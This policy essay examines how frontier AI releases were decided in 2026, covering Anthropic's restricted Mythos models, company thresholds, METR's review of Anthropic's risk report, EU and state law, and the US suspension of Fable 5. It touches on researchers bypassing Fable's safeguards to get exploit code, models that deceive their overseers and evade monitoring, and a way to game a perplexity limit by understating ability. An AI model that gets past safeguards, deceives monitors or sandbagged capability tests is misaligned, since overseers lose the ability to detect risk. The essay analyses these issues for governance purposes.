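In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. The company withheld it from the public and gave access to about a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to some 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It did this so they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

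Anthropic's policy did not require this decision. Its thresholds cover weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks by users. Anthropic stated in the system card (the safety document published with the model) that the policy had not prompted the decision. Five days before the announcement, the company had clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate.

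OpenAI's framework would have treated the same model differently, because it requires safeguards before deploying a model with "High" cyber capability. Google DeepMind also has a cyber threshold, but it may count a small, private deployment as less risky and may skip the full capability assessment for a few trusted testers. The model would therefore have come under a written test at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whereas Anthropic restricted it at its own discretion.

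Limiting access to people who maintain software was a sensible use of discretion, because it kept much of the benefit and removed much of the danger. A few dozen organisations can repair much of the software that everybody relies on, whereas the risk of misuse grows with the number of users. The decision was less favourable to small software makers outside the group, who faced the same future attackers without the same help. The head start would also last only until somebody else released a similar model.

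Still, a company that wanted access had only a general description of who qualified, and users had no published test for when a wider release would be safe. Anthropic's motive for delaying Mythos was also harder to judge because its policy had no cyber threshold at the time that the company could point to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later listed the delay among the costly things his company had done for safety. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that people could suggest ulterior motives for each item.

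### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to apply even a fairly precise criterion. One way to meet it is for AI progress to double in speed, so that two years of progress happen in one, probably because AI is doing the research. If the combined effect of more computing power and better methods normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Anthropic compares the pace of progress with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help, over at least three generations of models.

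Staff can't determine that result directly from a test. In February 2026 Anthropic said that ruling out that an earlier version of the threshold had been met required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It clarified the definition in April and revised it again in July to exclude steady or slowing progress, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

On 10 November Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic's system card for its new model Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says the company doesn't think that model meets the threshold, though it is uncertain. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, because one is about a company's progress and the other about a single model. But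 the distinction affects what Anthropic has to do, because the policy attaches some duties, such as outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, to "highly capable" models.

Meeting the threshold doesn't block a release. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, closely monitor its internal AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish a report with outside review. For the industry as a whole, it recommends requiring a strong argument that no user, employee or AI system will cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has to delay on its own only under its commitments about competitors.

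Later that month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. He presented these steps as voluntary. As with Mythos Preview, the company was more cautious than its written criteria required.

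### METR's review of the risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models as low. These are models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The report supports this rating with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at causing harm unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably catch most dangerous behaviour.

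METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

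The reason for the agreement matters because an argument from limited ability stops holding as models improve, and the report covered models only up to 15 July. Once a model can deceive its overseers well, Anthropic will have to rely on its claims about alignment and monitoring, which METR found inadequate. Anthropic's policy allows for this change, stating that the case for safety may at first depend heavily on what models can't do.

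Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic supplied extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, and METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything. METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. When a criterion is this hard to measure, outside review is most useful for exposing borderline cases that the company might otherwise report as clear passes.

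Outside reviewers also need to know whether the people deciding understand the evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that a long safety document no longer proves this, because developers work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write such documents. It proposes that decision-makers show they can explain and challenge the argument for release. The researchers have devised tests for this but haven't yet tried them on anyone. In Anthropic's August report, the company's own AI model, Claude, reviews the misalignment assessment. This may catch mistakes, but it can't show that an executive has understood them.

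David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned in protest, argues that people need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws, at the companies' culture (quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). His experience is a reason to take this seriously, but outsiders can observe a missed deadline or a broken promise much more easily than a culture.

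### The EU's code and the power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission approved in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

The code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers, usually based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. It must justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risks are acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case the assessment is wrong or safeguards fail. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks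 acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model, withdraw it or not release it.

The code sets a clearer default than the companies' voluntary texts, because signatories promise not to proceed unless they can establish that the risk is acceptable. It also closes some gaps in scope. Anthropic's thresholds omit cyberattacks and OpenAI's tracked categories omit manipulation, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its 2026 document on legal compliance, has tiers for all four of the code's risks. But the code doesn't fix the acceptable level of risk, so two signatories could set different tiers for the same danger and both comply, as long as each can defend its choice to the Commission's AI Office.

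The code handles comparisons between models more cautiously than the companies do. A signatory may do less work on a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one whose risks have already passed a full assessment. The companies' marginal-risk clauses instead let a company compare its model with a rival's, which may be dangerous.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can ask a company to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", and it can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allows such requests where they are "necessary and appropriate", a loose criterion for so large a power. But a company could challenge a recall in the EU courts, where judges would apply the proportionality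 test they used for the antibiotic in *Pfizer*. As in that case, they would probably let the Commission decide what level of risk is acceptable.

### "Unreasonable risk" in California and New York

American state legislators have twice tried to write a release criterion into law. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included attacks with mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of more than $100 million, and certain modified versions of them.

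Legislators borrowed the phrase from product-safety and negligence law, where it usually involves comparing a danger with the cost of removing it. The bill didn't define the phrase, but it listed factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, such as the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers. Under that last factor, the standard would have risen or fallen with the level of care across the industry.

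Opponents argued that a developer couldn't know before release what a court would later call unreasonable. Companies that publish their models' weights were particularly worried, because strangers can retrain those models for purposes the companies never intended. Supporters replied that the law already expects companies to take reasonable care with dangerous products, and that the big developers had publicly promised to test for these harms anyway. That answers the objection that the duty was new, but to make the comparison, developers would still need a way to estimate the probability of an attack that has never happened.

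Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly on other grounds. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings. He thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

California later dropped the release test in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, assess their models and decide whether safeguards are adequate. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in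 damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. Violations can bring fines of up to $1 million each.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing California's SB 53, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait, so SB 53 requires companies to disclose what they know in the meantime. This approach is reasonable, provided that somebody checks the disclosures. The report accordingly recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems.

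Requiring companies to follow frameworks they write themselves also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a legal compliance document separate from their main safety policy, and OpenAI says its main policy includes practices that go beyond the law. Calvin, whose criticism Mowshowitz relays, calls Anthropic's compliance document weaker than its main policy and objects that nothing in it binds the company's internal use of models. The FDA similarly got into trouble over e-cigarettes on the one point where its guidance had been definite.

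New York, like California, moved from a proposed prohibition on release to a law without one, but did so within a single bill. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office to oversee it and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

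California and New York can punish a developer for breaking its own framework or hiding an incident, but not for setting a low standard and meeting it. Neither state will be able to rule in advance that a model is too dangerous to release. Some federal proposals would create that power.

### Compute and perplexity as yardsticks

Lawmakers who want something firmer than "acceptable" or "unreasonable" usually turn to *training compute*, the number of calculations used to create a model. A common approximation for today's language models is:

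Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 9 × 10²⁵ calculations. This exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities it regulates. It is just below the 10²⁶ threshold in the Californian and New York laws, which the model would also exceed if it were trained on 12% more text.

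Training compute is a consistent and predictable criterion because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and two inspectors with the same records will get nearly the same answer. It is a poor measure of danger, partly because training methods improve. If the compute needed for the same ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in three. Compute also doesn't measure safeguards. If outsiders retrain a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents so that it helps with them, the total compute stays almost the same.

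The laws use compute to decide who has to do an assessment. These weaknesses would make it unsuitable for deciding which models may be released, but a rough filter is acceptable for assigning assessments as long as officials can adjust it. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and a company above it can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risks.

Lawmakers could instead base a limit on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text:

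Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in a test passage, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two tokens in a passage has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Unlike compute, perplexity measures something the finished model can do, so more efficient training methods wouldn't let a model avoid a perplexity threshold.

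However, a developer could game such a limit by making its model's predictions less confident without changing their order. If a word's probability dropped from 1/2 to 1/3, for example, the model would still pick the same word, but its perplexity on such words would rise from 2 to 3, and it would appear less able than it was. An auditor who could inspect the model might correct for this trick, but not necessarily for others.

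A limit on perplexity could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at writing software or planning an experiment without making it better at predicting text, so it can improve abilities that the limit doesn't measure, including some dangerous ones.

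## The US government's reviews of frontier models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government took two frontier models off the market for nearly three weeks, although it had no published test for deciding when a model is too dangerous. President Trump had signed an order ten days earlier to set up voluntary reviews of frontier models, but officials suspended the two models under a power that Congress had created to control exports.

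### A voluntary review with a classified test

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, designates each model after consulting other officials.

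The officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that Trump had scrapped a planned 90-day window after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies in their competition with China.

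The order doesn't say what happens if officials find a serious danger or need more than 30 days. It says that nothing in this part authorises a licensing or preclearance requirement, so by default a developer may release its model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the reviews could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. But the order didn't change agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

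### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity, much as Mythos Preview had in April. Before the launch, the US government, a British government institute and several private organisations helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total.

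On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from letting any foreign national use either model without a licence. The restriction included foreign nationals in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

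Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of the bypass. It described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. In later tests, Anthropic found that every other model it tried could write the same exploit code, including several of its own older and weaker models. The statement also argued that no developer can yet prevent every bypass, so recalling models over narrow ones would halt new releases across the industry.

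These tests are good evidence that the reported bypass added little risk, though Anthropic ran them itself. They are weaker evidence about future bypasses. Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that somebody would probably eventually find a universal bypass, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. An official who took the Amazon report as a sign that such a bypass was close could have worried about Fable without thinking the reported flaws mattered much.

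The government's public account is much shorter. Fortune (2026) reports that officials feared people could get around the guardrails. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass said two weeks later that the department had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security".

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Bloomberg made the Commerce letter public on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, with which Commerce can confidentially tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce can use this power overnight.

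The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter covered foreign nationals from every country and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a better-fitting statute, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States may count as sending it to that person's home country. But someone who asks Fable a question sees only the reply, not the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

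Commerce could respond that users can copy a model's abilities through *distillation*, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that this argument is enough, because the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. If Commerce had no power over domestic users, it could still have tried to restrict people abroad, but that depends on the same unsettled question of whether a model's reply is an export.

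The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that the models and their outputs are "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. Unless a court rules on the question, Commerce can send the same kind of letter to another developer.

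### How the models came back

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a limited set of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a commentary on the episode, counts more than 100 American institutions in this group. The less protected model returned first. That makes sense if officials mainly feared misuse by strangers, because they could check who received Mythos.

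Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the reported technique. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks as an effort to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

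Neither side published the success rate that officials had wanted. If a classifier missed exactly 1% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few replies that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might catch somebody who keeps trying. Whether 99% is enough depends on how well those other defences work, and the next developer cannot find out whether the government thinks it is enough.

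Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the safeguards from before and after the change. By Anthropic's account, they agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the suspension is harder to explain, since the safeguards were supposedly the reason for it.

Anthropic also committed to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, warn officials promptly about serious bypasses, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. The company presented these commitments as partly a continuation of existing work, so it is unclear which of them, if any, Commerce demanded in return for lifting the controls.

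The suspension also hurt defenders. Just Security notes that many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. A week before the letter, Trump had instructed the national security agencies to make sure no company could cut them off from an AI system they depended on. Commerce then forced Anthropic to cut America's allies off from Mythos. No public document shows that officials counted the attacks Mythos would have stopped.

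### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reported on 29 June that OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was also waiting for government approval. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) describes what followed as a two-week gated rollout, in which only approved organisations had access.

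No known order required OpenAI to accept this. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, thinks the process relied on government pressure and the companies' likely judgment that resisting would hurt them more than complying. That is plausible, because Commerce had just shown how quickly it could shut down a competitor's product. Declining a review can therefore carry a large and unknown risk even if the review is officially voluntary.

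On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework the executive order called for, but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Semafor reported that the White House didn't plan to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions about it that had no public answers: which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

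The vetting would reportedly cover only the most advanced products of American developers, which would spare small companies an expensive process. But it would also exclude the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which could write the same exploit code as Fable in Anthropic's tests.

De Mooy also cites reports that, a few days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Outsiders therefore know less than before about the evidence, and they also have no criteria to compare it with.

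### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each promised four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
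- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the results and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several AI companies, but it concerns past conduct.

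The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they would introduce the technical controls. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

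An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement names no common auditor and no single testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. An auditor could confirm, for example, that a company's monitoring catches 90% of test attacks, but would have no agreed figure to compare that with. None of the four layers determines when a model is safe enough to release.

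### Whether the suspension was arbitrary

The strongest objection to the suspension is that nobody could have predicted it. Government testers had worked on Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch, and Trump's order had just disclaimed any preclearance requirement. R Street goes too far legally in arguing that Commerce imposed the regime the order had ruled out, because the disclaimer covers only one section of the order and another section preserves agencies' existing powers. But even a developer who read the whole order closely would not have known that one narrow bypass could shut down a product three days after launch.

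The Amazon report was new information, but a published criterion could have covered it by setting how serious a bypass must be before the government acts. Anthropic could then have disputed whether this bypass was serious enough.

Commerce's reasons were almost as thin. The need for confidentiality might explain why the public didn't get a full account, but it explains less well why Anthropic got no specific details in writing. Commerce had also treated cloud computing as a service in the past. American agencies normally must acknowledge and justify a change of position, and the brief statements from Lutnick and Kass did neither.

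It is harder to tell whether Commerce treated similar cases differently. R Street objects that the reported bypass also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which remained on sale. This objection is strong if that bypass was the only danger. But Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a broader bypass could expose more in Fable than in GPT-5.5. The later restrictions on GPT-5.6 also suggest that officials were worried about the most capable models in general. Even so, OpenAI got a gradual launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product its customers were already using.

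Former White House adviser Dean Ball called the suspension "baffling" because the administration had been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China, yet it cut off even close allies from Anthropic's models. Both decisions were supposed to be based on the same concern about foreign access to powerful AI.

There were also grounds to suspect a motive unrelated to security. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was still challenging that label in court when the Commerce letter arrived. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 and the fairly quick end to the suspension fit a security motive better than retaliation. But Commerce gave no specific reason,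 so outsiders can't check whether its stated concern fits the facts.

### The case for secrecy and discretion

The government has some good reasons not to publish everything. If it disclosed exactly which cyber tasks it tests, foreign intelligence services might learn what the NSA considers dangerous and perhaps what the NSA itself can do. Semafor's columnist adds that early access gives the government a head start on both cyberattack and defence, and that this advantage would be worth keeping private.

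He also thinks critics overestimate what there is to disclose, because nobody has a good test yet. He compares AI with aviation in the 1920s, when people could already fly but making flight safe would take decades of accidents, research and regulation. Kaplow's account of rules and standards supports some discretion here, because frontier models are few and change quickly.

Speed also matters, because a serious bypass could spread online within hours, whereas an American agency needs months or years to write a binding rule. If the Amazon researchers had found a reliable way to make Fable attack power stations, few people would have wanted Commerce to invite public comments before acting.

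De Mooy replies to the security argument with an example from export control. For decades the government has published thresholds for controlled products, such as the length of encryption keys or the performance of computer hardware, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations without knowing those methods.

This precedent is helpful but imperfect, because an engineer can read the length of an encryption key from the product's design, while no such number exists for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. De Mooy therefore suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, combined with classified tests for the models it flags. Developers would know whether to expect a review, but not how to pass it.

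The other two arguments support flexibility more than secrecy. Outside researchers are more likely to find mistakes in crude tests, as manufacturers did with the density figure for titanium dioxide in the EU. Officials also don't need mature science to publish how long a review may last, who must supply the evidence and what happens if the results are inconclusive, and publishing these rules wouldn't help an attacker.

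A government can also act quickly and explain itself afterwards. When the EU provisionally banned the antibiotic virginiamycin, it gave scientific reasons and set a deadline for reviewing the ban. Commerce could have suspended Fable on the Friday night and sent Anthropic a written explanation the following week. Commerce had more than two weeks to do so before it lifted the controls.

### Proposals for a federal release decision

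De Mooy's five questions are a useful checklist, because each corresponds to something that developers or their customers couldn't find out in 2026:

| Question | De Mooy's suggested answer | Public position by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Publish the capabilities and standard of evidence that count | Only that the test concerns cyber capabilities |
| How long can a review last? | A fixed maximum, then release unless officials invoke a defined legal power | Up to 30 days, with no stated start or rule for extensions |
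| Who gets early access? | Criteria that outsiders can read | About 100 organisations, with no published criteria |
| How can a developer object? | Written reasons, a way out of the restriction, and an appeal to another authority | No published procedure |
| What will the public learn? | Yearly statistics and prompt notice of any restriction | No public reporting requirement |

De Mooy's fixed time limit would mostly help a company waiting for permission to launch, as OpenAI was. Anthropic's models were already on sale, so the company would have gained more from written reasons and an appeal. Releasing by default is reasonable for a model that its developer can still switch off, but riskier for one whose weights the developer intends to publish. De Mooy would also let officials order a limited delay to get more evidence, and they would probably need that delay before a model's weights are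 published.

Dario Amodei's proposal mainly addresses the weak legal basis. On 10 June, two days before the suspension, he called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. In its statement on the suspension, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

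With such a statute, officials would no longer have to argue that a chatbot's reply is an export. But Congress would have to write the criteria and procedures into it. A statute that simply let Commerce block any "unsafe" model would have made the June letter lawful but no easier to predict.

Critics see self-interest in Anthropic's position. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, blamed the suspension on Amodei's own "fear mongering". Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, responded to further proposals that Amodei published in November. He argues in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that American developers are losing ground to cheaper Chinese models and want barriers they can define themselves.

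An established company can gain from expensive mandatory tests that smaller competitors struggle to afford, but that motive doesn't determine whether the tests are needed. Anthropic itself lost its best product for 19 days when the government first used a power to block releases. Desai's practical objection is harder to answer, because officials can't block models above a capability threshold without a way to measure it, and Amodei concedes that the necessary measurements are still in development.

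De Mooy reports that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft in July, combines transparency duties, independent audits and security tests with a compute threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. The threshold would make it easier to tell which models are covered, and the audits could give the public some evidence about reviews that now happen in private. These measures would do less to establish which test results should stop a release.

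*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, addresses inconsistency more directly. Under the proposal, federal agencies and national laboratories would sort models into hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. They would publish the levels within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants.

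Two equally dangerous models would then need the same safeguards, whoever made them. The proposal is modeled on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Inspectors can measure the nuclear material in a building, but an AI model's level would depend on tests that may miss some of its abilities. Six months is a short time to agree on those tests, but even a rough published scale that officials revise each year would give developers more notice than they had in June.

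AI companies are developing a narrower scale that is directly relevant to the Fable dispute. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed rating safeguard bypasses by how much ability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to discover. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that each factor is scored from zero to three and that the gain in ability matters most. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work, the bypass in the Amazon report would score zero for ability gained.

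With such a scale, Commerce and Anthropic could have argued about a particular score instead of exchanging general claims about danger. But the scale compares each bypass with the tools available at the time, so a bypass that scores three in 2026 might score zero in 2028 even if it helps attackers just as much. The companies' marginal-risk clauses have the same weakness. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

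Some people would rather keep the government out of release decisions. Adam Thierer, an analyst at R Street, called the suspension a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI. R Street warns that any future administration could use the same export power against a company it finds inconvenient, without showing actual harm. This is a serious objection to a loosely worded licensing law, but Trump's order had already disclaimed licensing, and the disclaimer didn't protect Anthropic. People who want no federal release power would therefore need Congress to limit the older export powers, and would still have to explain who should stop a dangerous release if its developer won't.

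Congress is unlikely to create a strong power over model releases soon. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that Democrats will hold at least 250 House and 56 Senate seats from January 2027. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin sees better prospects for bipartisan measures, such as whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports to Congress.
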